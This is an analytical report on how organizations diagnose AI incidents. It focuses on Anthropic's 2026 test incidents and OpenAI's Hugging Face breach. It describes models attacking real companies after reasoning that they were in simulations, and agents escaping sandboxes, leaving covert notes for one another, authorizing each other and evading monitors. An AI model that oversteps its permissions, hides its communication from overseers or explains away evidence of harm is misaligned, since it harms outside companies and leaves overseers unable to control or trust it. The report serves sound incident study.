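Studies of AI services provide a way to see the principle at work. All three in this table come from Microsoft systems.

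| Study | Incidents | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Yan and colleagues | Severe incidents in generative AI services, 2020–2024 | Infrastructure 27.2%, configuration 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, incorrect use by customers 14.1%, operating errors 12.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | About 1,300 incidents on GPU clusters, 2023–2024 | GPU faults 52.5%; the rest include networking, system software, frameworks and users' own applications |
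| Ranganathan and colleagues | 156 severe incidents in running models for customers, April–June 2025 | Inference engine 60%, infrastructure 20%, model configuration 16%, operations 4% |

The last row comes from *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025). An inference engine is the software that loads a trained model and computes its answers, and its most common failures in their data were request timeouts. The three breakdowns differ mostly because the researchers studied different parts of the system. For example, incidents collected from GPU clusters will include many GPU faults.

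None of these studies has a category for a model that runs correctly but behaves badly because of how it was trained. Ranganathan and colleagues' model category covers problems like invalid weights, missing headers and output garbled by a wrong setting. In the data of Chen, Yan and colleagues, 10.7% of the incidents involved poor-quality responses, and the potential causes they give for unexpected output are faulty hardware, misconfiguration, code defects and misuse. These may well have been the true causes, since a broken GPU can make a model produce gibberish, and Chen, Yan and colleagues built their categories from the engineers' own records instead of starting with a fixed list. Still, people who run models generally can't retrain them, so they have little reason to look for a cause in the training data. If any of those incidents did originate in training, they would have been classified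 under a different cause.

The studies also had to choose one cause when an incident had several. Ranganathan and colleagues took the cause that appeared earliest in the written summary. Chen, Yan and colleagues took the one that stood out most in the incident and the engineers' discussion. Both rules set, after the event, where to stop looking for causes, and both carry over any slant in the original write-up. To check their labels, the researchers had people classify incidents independently. Agreement was close to perfect (0.89 and 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). This shows that the labels are consistent, but two people following the same rule would agree just as well if the summary named the wrong cause.

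In everyday work, the rule for when to stop investigating can be cruder. One respondent to the Vista survey complained of colleagues who "do just enough to convince themselves it isn't their problem" and then pass the bug to whoever seems closer to it. If each team stops once it has ruled out its own part, an incident can pass through many teams without anyone looking at how the parts fit together.

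### Which fixes the team can make

People's power to fix things can also affect their diagnosis, because they may prefer causes they can do something about. In *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg and colleagues (2010) interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators from different fields. They learned that many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", meaning those that already had a practical remedy. This is the most direct testimony of bias at any of the five points, and it comes from people describing their own profession. Such an investigation may still prevent a repeat, but it will reveal little about causes that nobody yet knows how to remove.

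Engineers don't always infer the cause of a fault from the fix available to them. Chen, Yan and colleagues attributed 21.5% of the generative AI incidents to code bugs, but only 7.6% of the fixes were code changes. Staff under time pressure restored an earlier version, changed a setting or improvised, and 19.7% of the incidents resolved without intervention. Engineers could still record a bug as the cause when they had used a quicker remedy. Explaining the fault separately from the emergency repair seems to protect the diagnosis to some extent, provided that somebody comes back to write the explanation.

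A fix can also make a wrong diagnosis look right. Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, studied one manufacturing firm's attempts to improve two core processes. The firm shortened the time products spent in the factory, but a similar effort in product development largely failed. Managers tended to blame the engineers' lack of discipline, while the engineers were struggling to learn a new process on top of their normal workload.

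The error sustains itself because its early effects seem to confirm it. A manager who sees poor results has to decide whether the process is bad or the staff aren't trying hard enough. If the manager blames the staff and pressures them, output rises almost immediately, because people work longer and skip training, maintenance and improvement. The manager takes this as proof that they had been slacking. When the skipped work later causes results to fall again, the delay hides the connection to the pressure, and the decline looks like another lapse in effort. Repenning and Sterman's model of this process shows that such beliefs can lock an organization into conflict and mistrust. The model shows that the mechanism is possible, and the single case makes it plausible, but neither establishes how common it is.

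After a safety incident, a successful fix appears to confirm whichever cause a team chose, because removing any necessary cause prevents a repeat. Suppose a model attacks outside companies from a test network, and the attacks stop when engineers seal the network. The network may have been the whole problem, or the model may still assume that it has permission to attack but be unable to reach anybody. Engineers would see the same result in both cases, so they have no reason to look again until the model is working somewhere less well sealed.

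### When the next team is another company

All five points become harder to manage when the parts belong to different firms. For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects about the kinds of questions found in responsible AI guidelines, such as how a system might harm people. The engineers often felt that these questions were outside their responsibility, abilities or power to act, and tended to see them as work for whoever came before or after them in the supply chain.

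Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that people can use without knowing what is inside. The developer of a general-purpose component can reasonably say that its harms depend on the application, while the application's developer can reasonably say that the component's behavior was already fixed when it arrived. When both are right about the limits of their own control, there may be no one looking for harms that arise from the combination.

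The interviews are limited evidence about how engineers diagnose faults. Twenty-seven people can reveal a way of thinking but not how common it is. They were also discussing responsibility in general, often for harms that had not happened, rather than investigating an actual failure. An engineer who says that preventing a harm is somebody else's job might still identify its cause correctly. But giving up responsibility early could hinder a later investigation, because people who regard a harm as outside their job are unlikely to have kept the records that would explain it.

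### Do specialists diagnose better?

Dividing the work might make diagnosis more accurate, because specialists know things that others don't. In an incident that Yang and colleagues describe, a training job produced a warning that it could not open a network device. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, attributed the warning to a probable hardware failure and suggested a test that doesn't work inside the software containers on those machines. Azure's engineers knew that the device carried only control traffic. The user had listed it by mistake in a setting meant for the fast data network, so the warning was misleading to anyone who didn't know what the device was for.

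The routing software that Gao and colleagues built supports the same view. It uses the physical network team's own monitoring data to determine whether that team is responsible for a fault, with precision and recall of about 98%. One team's data can therefore be nearly enough to tell whether that team is at fault, at least for a component as heavily instrumented as a network. The software was less reliable when conditions changed, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in a few weeks of a two-year period, despite frequent retraining.

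But engineers who can rule out their own component may still not know which other component is at fault. In Gao and colleagues' cases, the database experts could confirm that the database was healthy but had to guess about the network. Dividing engineers into teams may therefore make diagnosis more accurate for faults inside a component and less accurate for mismatches between components. If so, the overall effect depends on how common each kind of fault is, which none of these studies measured.

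A 1958 study by DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon comes closer to isolating the effect of a person's department. Twenty-three executives of one company read the same business case and named the most important problem facing the firm it described. Five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other 17. Everybody had the same evidence, so routing and access can't explain the difference. The sample was tiny, though, and the study couldn't measure accuracy because the case had no correct answer. In a larger 1988 study, James Walsh found little sign that managers saw problems only in terms of their own specialty.

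Applying this to AI developers takes care because some layers of an AI system are harder to rule out as the cause of a failure than others. A database team can check processor load and query times and declare its component healthy in minutes. Nobody can do the same for a model's dispositions. Investigators might therefore blame the model by default once every other team has ruled out its own component. They might just as easily blame the network and look no further, because they can demonstrate that a connection was open but can only infer a disposition from behavior. Team structure alone doesn't predict which will happen.

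## Why did Anthropic change its account of its 2026 test incidents?

On July 30, 2026, when Anthropic first explained how its models had broken into real companies during tests, it blamed mostly an open network connection. Less than six weeks later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it attributed much more of the fault to the models. Anthropic had already known several of the most telling facts when it gave its first explanation. This is one of the few cases in which a developer publicly changed its attribution and outsiders can see a good part of the evidence behind the change.

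### Four incidents

The Opus 4.7 case was one of four incidents in Irregular's hacking exercises, and the other three involved the same false prompt, open connection and missing filters.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the real public registry for Python software, under a name it expected staff at an invented company to install. It spent most of the run getting past PyPI's sign-up requirements, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that routinely check new packages. One firm's system leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that firm's live database.

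An internal research model, which Anthropic doesn't plan to release, lost its target when the practice machine shut down on schedule. It tested whether the internet it could reach was real, concluded that it was inside a replica, and broke into an unrelated company's system nearby. It stopped when it recognized the company's name.

Anthropic did not learn of the fourth incident until August. Its review began on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and an automated search of 141,006 runs found the first three incidents within a day. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator, and learned that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's machine in January. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon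 the exercise, but the command for doing so failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times before the run ended.

The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents again, and Anthropic reports no others as severe. This is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic's own tests of its monitors later showed that a model's written reasoning can mislead another model that reads it.

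### Three accounts in six weeks

| | July 30 | August 31 | September 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the failure lay | "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" | Operational security, plus two alignment issues | A configuration error, which exposed misaligned behavior |
| What the models believed | The real systems were part of the exercise | They may have read the evidence so as to keep that belief | Their reasoning was biased, to varying degrees, against contrary evidence |
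| Fault in the models | Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behavior | Motivated reasoning and recklessness | Biased reasoning and recklessness |
| Basis | Review of the transcripts | Preliminary investigation | Transcripts, follow-up questions, resampling, interpretability and simulations |

Anthropic's July and September accounts overlap, so the change was less than a full replacement of one cause with another. In July, Anthropic had already reported that Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that a system was real. It had also quoted Mythos 5's remark that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and described how the model's reasoning then returned to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic still held that sealed environments would have prevented the incidents.

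Anthropic did broaden its standard for calling something an alignment failure, and this part of the revision needed no new evidence. In July, it stressed that it had seen no model pursuing a goal of its own. It repeated that finding in September but no longer took it as a reason to look mainly at the test setup. A model that harms outsiders to finish its assigned task has departed from what its developer intended, even if it has no other goal.

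In July, Anthropic also excused the models by arguing that the false prompt had led them to think, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation. How well a mistaken belief excuses someone depends on whether the evidence supported it or the believer explained the evidence away. In September the company withdrew its strong claims about what Claude believed, conceding that it had based them solely on what Claude wrote.

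Anthropic also changed its assessment of individual cases. In July it saw the internal research model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign that more advanced models behave better, although it warned against reading much into three isolated incidents. By September it thought the decision might have been luck, and Mythos 5 had replaced Opus 4.7 as the most worrying case.

Press coverage of the September assessment differed in emphasis. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* still attributed the incidents to the false description of the environment and the models' belief in it. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* opened with Anthropic's concern about Mythos 5's recklessness. The assessment is long enough to support either reading.

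### What the experiments showed about Mythos 5

Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly written this in its chain of thought (the reasoning text it produces between actions) only three times, or about 1% of the time.

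This gap is less damning than it looks because the copies had not seen the prompt that denied internet access. Some of the difference may come from the original model's ordinary willingness to trust instructions. The researchers also asked the copies directly whether each output was real, a question the original model skipped 27% of the time.

The false prompt alone can't explain why the model's answers to follow-up questions changed. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250 of almost 1,900, the figure was about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the package. The prompt had been there from the start, and evidence that the internet was real accumulated while the acknowledgments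 declined.

The model's answers also depended on their apparent audience. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in general and 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that no operator would see. When it admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it backed away from the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%.

Resampling is the most direct test of the July account. Researchers re-ran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, after adding signs that the network was real, such as genuine certificate details. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of these re-runs, up from 11%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made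 the attack less common.

But the model's belief did matter when researchers inserted a line saying that the host was live and not a replica. The model then never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Mythos 5 apparently held back when it was certain that outsiders might get hurt and went ahead when it was only fairly sure, which is close to the ordinary meaning of recklessness. The July explanation also still holds in part, since a truthful prompt might have made the model certain.

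Interpretability, which examines a model's internal activity, added little. One tool, which turns that activity into a paragraph of text, showed a signal that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions for which Mythos 5 had described it as simulated. A different tool showed that words of doubt such as "perhaps" were slightly more active in those passages than in comparable ones. The first tool's output can include made-up content and the second gives only single words, and Anthropic treats neither result as decisive.

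### Different faults in the other models

When researchers asked Opus 4.7 during the attack whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. In 75% of cases, it also said that it had permission. When researchers then asked who had granted that permission, it answered every time that nobody had.

Resampling confirmed that the model's behavior depended on permission. In unaltered re-runs, it engaged with the real site about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed an established business left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and nearly all of that engagement was reading without changing anything. An explicit note from the operator lowered it to zero. The July explanation, that the models mistook real systems for simulated ones, therefore fits Opus 4.7 badly, since it thought a real company was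 taking part in the exercise.

The internal research model took seriously the question of whether the internet was real and wrote about it at length, but still settled on the convenient answer. Separate copies judged 66% of the evidence from that stretch to be real, compared with 31% for the model at the time. When researchers re-ran the point where it had recognized the company and stopped, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. Anthropic therefore now suspects that it stopped by luck, though a model with a small chance of stopping at each step may well stop eventually.

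One experiment on this model suggests that the harness was partly at fault. Researchers added an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had broken. In every re-run, it then gave up within four turns of finding its target gone. In the January case, the exit command existed but didn't work. Together, these findings make the lack of a working exit a strong candidate for a but-for cause. Anthropic's July phrase about a harness failure was therefore more accurate here than the company could have known.

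Anthropic also tested whether a reminder of the rules would stop Mythos 5. A statement limiting the model to the systems named in its task stopped it immediately 90% of the time when that statement was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time after three more turns of its own activity. The researchers saw the same momentum in the other two cases they studied in depth. This casts some doubt on the July suggestion that clearer limits in the prompt would likely have kept Claude off the internet, because the model would have read those limits hours before they mattered. But these re-runs began with the model already close to doing harm, and an early instruction might have kept it from getting that far.

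All these experiments depend on judgment. Models graded most of the outputs, and the researchers could not check every grade. Anthropic says it still trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because its staff have the most experience interpreting them. This preference is a little awkward because the assessment withdrew earlier claims for relying on a chain of thought, but the revised reading doesn't depend on any single method.

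### Putting other models in the same situation

A few transcripts can show how one run went wrong, but not whether the model tends to go wrong. Anthropic therefore built exercises in which an automated auditor simulates the outside world. In one, the only solution to a hacking task lay outside the permitted systems. In another, a model could not complete ordinary technical tasks without probing or breaking the boundary of the test environment. The figures are the share of runs in which a model did so at least once.

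| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking task | Attempt to cross the boundary in other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The 82% for Mythos 5 is the strongest reason to attribute part of the failure to the model. Every model faced broadly the same broken task, so the setup alone can't explain why one did serious harm more than twice as often as any other.

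Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its environment, but Sonnet 4.6 has a higher figure in the table. On the hacking task, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved much better than Mythos 5 but somewhat worse than Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, so a low rate in the simulation evidently doesn't guarantee good behavior outside it.

Anthropic also acknowledges that the models did severe harm only when they had written, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. In about three quarters of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted the machines as real but took the people for bots or actors. That inference was reasonable, because the auditor's messages read like a machine's. The auditor also tries to draw out bad behavior, so the absolute rates are probably too high.

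### No single origin in training

After finding a disposition, Anthropic looked for its source by searching the reinforcement learning runs for milder cases of biased reasoning, such as a model arguing that a shortcut was within the letter of the rules. If training had been rewarding this reasoning, it should have become more common over time. In Mythos 5, the share of training episodes containing it fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late in training.

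Behavior more like the incident was rarer. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or application was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which were impossible to solve because of a defect. The model was right that these environments were simulated. Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

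Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 stands out. Training for one included early versions of tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, for instance by giving the model an impossible job and rewarding it only for accepting that the job couldn't be done. The company suspected that these tasks made the model lazy. Training for the other version left them out and also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks removing the tasks was a mistake.

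A later experiment supports this. Researchers took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training, whose biased reasoning averaged about 5.2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, and trained it on a wider set of such tasks. Its average fell to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model, so the tasks would probably have helped. But several older models scored as badly as the midway version or worse, so dropping the tasks removed a partial remedy and didn't create the habit. Anthropic treated the decision to drop them as one contributor and reported that it could not identify a single root cause.

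### Does the change follow team lines?

Anthropic published the July post under the heading of its Frontier Red Team, a group that probes models for dangerous capabilities, and the September assessment under "Alignment". It also credits its Alignment team with *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), an October study of a separate case at Britain's AI Security Institute. These labels fit a reading of the revision as a handover from people who run tests to people who study models, but the July and September headings don't show who wrote each document or who argued for which wording.

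The sequence also falls well short of testing the structural claim, which would require different teams to examine the same evidence. The investigators had transcripts and about a week in July, whereas in September they could draw on resampling, simulations and more than a month of further work.

Their assignments differed too. The July post was a disclosure explaining what had happened to outside companies and how Anthropic was responding. The September document was titled an alignment assessment, and Anthropic wrote that most of it would focus on the alignment layer, where its models had fallen short. Lundberg and colleagues' point about accident manuals applies here, since people who set out to examine a model's dispositions will mostly report on dispositions. This effect comes from how a company divides an inquiry, and it could occur even if the same staff wrote every part.

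It is also unclear what a biased team would have done. If people protect their own work, alignment researchers had reason to play down misalignment and would have been unlikely to volunteer that the company had removed useful alignment training. If people instead find the causes they know best, the September result is what one would expect from alignment researchers, but one would also expect it if the models really were misaligned.

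Some outside work favors this last possibility. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the case at the British institute and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating its human targets as simulated. They work for a different employer but have the same specialty.

Irregular's account is a useful comparison because the company owned the environment but not the models. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which Irregular published in August, traces most of the problems to internet access controls and attributes the choice of a name that belonged to a real domain to human oversight. The company says evaluations usually have to be finished within 48 to 72 hours, and it promises a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with customers. It doesn't believe the incident reveals anything notable about any particular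 model's behavior.

Irregular blamed itself rather than the models, which a firm simply shifting blame to outsiders would not have done. However, it depends on model developers for business, so it may have had a commercial reason to spare the models. Its argument is also weak, because saying that the target was so poorly defended that most leading models could have broken in explains why the attack was possible but not why a model carried it out.

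The two companies count the failures differently. Irregular describes a single underlying issue that began in one test scenario, whereas Anthropic wrote in July that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may be counting only the shared-name case, which it discusses at length.

Other developers' models also escaped from Irregular's tests, and the developers' first explanations resemble Anthropic's. OpenAI blamed a misconfigured environment and a fictional name that matched a real domain. *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"* (2026), a log kept by the programmer Simon Willison, includes a Meta spokesperson's statement that also blames a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google's models broke into three companies and, according to Google, stopped each time they identified the target as real. Companies with quite different internal structures thus first pointed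 to the open connection, perhaps because it was the easiest cause to establish, and perhaps because it was the least embarrassing.

The effect of an organizational boundary is clearer in a sentence from August, in which Anthropic wrote that its "internal security posture was not a contributing factor", since the internet was open in Irregular's environment and the models did not need to break out. This is right in a narrow sense, because stronger defenses around Anthropic's own machines would not have closed a connection at Irregular.

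Yet in the same post, Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on how the environment was configured, when it also needed checks that the environment was sealed and monitoring that could step in. Anthropic was responsible for those omissions, and correcting any one of them might have prevented the incidents. They fall outside "internal security posture" only if the phrase excludes how a company supervises its outside testers. Even if the sentence containing that phrase is accurate, it can steer readers away from part of the problem.

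### How far does haste explain it?

Anthropic gives a simpler explanation for its July error, that it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The dates support this. The company identified the three cases on July 24, notified Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27, and published on July 30, warning that the post reflected its current understanding. A month later, Anthropic still listed as open questions how far the models had realized they were on the real internet and whether they had knowingly disregarded the signs. It was using resampling, among other methods, to answer them.

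Speed explains why the July analysis was thin, but not why Anthropic made a claim about the models' sincere belief when it could have written just as quickly that it did not yet know what they believed. The phrase "closer to a harness and operational failure" comes from a list of ways in which Anthropic's incidents differed from OpenAI's. The list also included the points that Anthropic had discovered its own cases and that its models had used an open path. A company can easily judge itself generously when comparing itself with a competitor. But Anthropic also published the most damaging lines from Mythos 5's reasoning in the same post, which would be odd if it was trying to hide a model failure.

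The July reviewers' method may matter as much as their speed. They inferred what the models believed from what the models wrote, and Anthropic later found that one of its automated monitors could make the same mistake. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's chain of thought, but about half when researchers removed the reasoning and left the instructions, the actions and their results. Deadlines and team loyalty cannot explain that difference.

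## Why did OpenAI not connect the warnings before the Hugging Face breach?

OpenAI had good evidence before the harm was done, whereas Anthropic's investigators misjudged their evidence afterward. More than six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. A month later, on-call staff found the message board again. The tests continued after both discoveries, and the people who led the response to a related compromise in early July apparently did not know the board existed.

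The breach began during ExploitGym, a hacking exam in which an agent must attack flawed software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI ran it without the filters used in its released products, to measure its models' full capabilities. The exam has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The agents were meant to work alone and offline. Instead, they left notes for one another on the internal server that supplied software packages, divided up the work, reached the internet through that server and searched for help with the exam. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part.

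By then most of the agents already had their flags. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the post accompanying its technical report, many continued because they had read online that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve any scores.

### The warnings in order

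The table follows OpenAI's technical report of August 26, which describes the warnings in several different chapters.

| Date (2026) | Signal | Who saw it | How they classified it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using the message board; forbidden internet access | "An internal team" | Not stated | Not stated |
| June 27 | A scan for openings in the research network | Responders, after an alert from a cybersecurity tool | Activity by an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board and a route through the network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
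| July 4–6 | The package server failed; an alert followed on July 5 | Incident responders | A security incident, with an administrator-level compromise of the server | Took the server offline, revoked credentials, blocked the known flaw, rebuilt the server |
| July 7 | None recorded | – | A problem they believed they had fixed | Restarted the hacking tests |
| July 8–13 | Agents got back online, rebuilt the board and, from July 11, broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as its report shows | – | The tests continued |
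| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI staff | A supplier's breach that might affect OpenAI's data | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer |
| July 19 | Unusual use of credentials on the package server | Responders, after another alert from the cybersecurity tool | Unexpected model behavior in an ExploitGym run, with no known link to Hugging Face | Began stopping the runs |
| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Responders | Probably the same incident | Informed Hugging Face and blocked the test entirely |

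There was also at least one sign that nobody is known to have noticed. On July 6, less than twelve hours after the rebuilt server came online, it blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses. Those attempts suggest that some agents were still looking for a way out before the hacking tests had restarted. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring never alerted the researchers running the evaluation.

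Weekends and a holiday may have contributed to OpenAI's failure to connect the warnings. The three security responses began on Saturday June 27, Sunday July 5 and Sunday July 19, and fewer people are usually at work on weekends. WIRED points out that OpenAI hasn't explained why its alert came a day after the July 4 outage, but July 4 is a US public holiday. The July 19 alert arrived at about five in the morning in San Francisco, and responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI doesn't discuss weekend staffing, and it may have had plenty of people on duty.

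### What each response treated as the problem

Almost nothing is public about the May observation. OpenAI hasn't said what the team concluded or whether it told anyone. The team, or someone it told, may have judged the behavior harmless.

The June 27 response is better documented and harder to explain. Responders received the alert, traced the scan to its source and described what the agents were doing fairly accurately. Then the on-call staff advised letting the run continue. OpenAI gives no reason. Once staff learned that a hacking exam had set off the alert, they may have considered the scan a normal part of the test, although agents that pass notes and move through the company's network have gone beyond the test they were given. In the routing logs that researchers study at Microsoft, an alert like this could count as a success, because it reached people who could diagnose it and nobody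 had to pass it on.

On July 5, the responders found traces that human intruders typically leave, including an unauthorized account and unauthorized add-ons that could run commands. They treated the compromised server as the problem. Over two days, they removed the shared credentials from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths and limited what agents could ask the server to do. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed these steps had solved the problem.

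These repairs were sensible and addressed a real cause, but they did not change the agents' habits. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the start of the research model's training to June 11, so the model trained for weeks while the board and the route to the internet were available. On July 8, agents running that model invented another way to leave notes on the rebuilt server. If OpenAI had treated the model as part of the problem, it might have withdrawn it or examined its transcripts before running more tests. OpenAI did not withdraw the model until late July.

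The notes contained technical tips, but some agents also took them as permission to act. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent recognized that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization and continued. Other agents read the board, called the activity unethical and refused to join in. Repairing the server's software could not have revealed that some agents were treating posts on the board as permission.

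OpenAI and Hugging Face made the final connection almost by accident, when they matched the parts of the evidence each company held. OpenAI did not make it by putting its own warnings together. On July 20, its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials they had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own breach, and had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation.

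### What did the incident leaders know?

Accounts differ on how OpenAI responded in early July. OpenAI staff described the incident in early August at Black Hat, a security conference. Axios reported afterward that OpenAI had cleared the message board, and according to Willison's timeline, which is based on the video of the talk, the company deleted the messages. Fortune (2026) went further, reporting that OpenAI discovered the messages in early July and took away the agents' ability to post them. Readers of these accounts would naturally assume that the responders knew what they were removing.

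Three weeks later, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the existence of the board and the significance of the communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Its companion post describes the clearing of the board as a side effect of rebuilding the server. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, had already written in an August post, quoted by WIRED, that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point".

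The accounts broadly agree on what OpenAI did but differ on what its leaders understood. The earlier impression was that the leaders knew agents had been conspiring on a company server and restarted the tests anyway, whereas the later account says they restarted the tests because they had not been told. The later account is probably more accurate, because it is more specific and is attributed to a named executive, while the press reports condensed a short, dense talk. But it depends on OpenAI's own statements. METR (2026), which examined the agents' behavior with Redwood Research, lists the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation process as outside its scope.

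Even on the later account, the leaders had access to the evidence unless the agents had already deleted it. The agents had written their notes to the compromised server. OpenAI preserved that server's storage on July 5, two days before it restarted the tests, but someone would have had to think to read the notes.

### Between safety and security

OpenAI's explanation is that such behavior doesn't always fit its categories of safety and security incident. But the July 5 compromise fit the security category very well. It involved an intruder with administrator rights, a software flaw and a vendor to notify. The responders could explain and fix everything they saw without asking why the intruder, one of the company's own models, had behaved that way. Having a familiar category for the incident may have led them to stop investigating.

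The diagnosis fits the May observation better, since no server had failed and no outsider had complained. It fits another episode better still. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents working on timed web-search tasks left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German programmers' wiki, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. The posts began on May 24. On June 21, someone on OpenAI's network in San Francisco started browsing the wiki, and the posts stopped the next day. At least one person at OpenAI seems to have known, two weeks before the July compromise, that its agents would build a message board wherever they could write.

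OpenAI did not disclose the wiki episode until September, after outside researchers had published it. It explained that it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question", to be reported in research publications, whereas the Hugging Face breach went through conventional incident response. Agents had coordinated in much the same way in both cases. OpenAI was explaining why the public had not heard about the wiki, not why the July leaders had not heard about the message board. Still, people who regard such behavior as research material have little reason to report it to security. TNW notes that the wiki case could have given investigators a precedent, and that OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether they used it.

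This is the best public evidence that OpenAI's division of labor kept the warnings apart. The June 27 response fits that explanation less well, because a cybersecurity tool raised that alert and security responders also handled the July 5 compromise. If the on-call staff in June belonged to the same security organization, as seems likely, knowledge of the board was lost inside one specialty within eight days. That would be a failure to pass information upward or from one shift to the next, which a boundary between alignment and security would not explain. Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger reviews, in which findings got shorter at each level of management, may be a closer parallel than the studies of engineers arguing over whose bug it is.

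OpenAI also had a channel between the specialties before the breach. A monitor read the reasoning and actions of its internal coding agents, and AiNews reports that it automatically alerted both the safety oversight and security incident teams. OpenAI did not run such monitors on the hacking evaluations, so the gap was partly between different kinds of work.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, though the company developed this monitoring knowing what had gone wrong. An alert also might not have been enough. The June 27 alert came two weeks before the breach, and the people who investigated it decided the run could continue.

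### Lessons for security, lessons for alignment

OpenAI's technical report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment. In the security chapter, OpenAI concentrates on defenses. It says that groups of agents can find unknown flaws and combine them quickly, that attackers will soon use such groups deliberately, and that every protection therefore needs others that don't depend on it. In the alignment chapter, OpenAI traces the agents' behavior to training. Some training tasks had rewarded cheating and probing, the models had learned to keep trying for a very long time, and in rare cases they had learned to improvise channels for talking to one another. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the exam but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

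Much of this division follows the actual causes. A flawed package server would be dangerous even if every model behaved well, because a human intruder could exploit it. A model that had learned to cheat would still tend to cheat inside a secure sandbox. Each cause also has its own evidence and fix, so it would be reasonable to explain the incident in two chapters even at a company without separate alignment and security teams.

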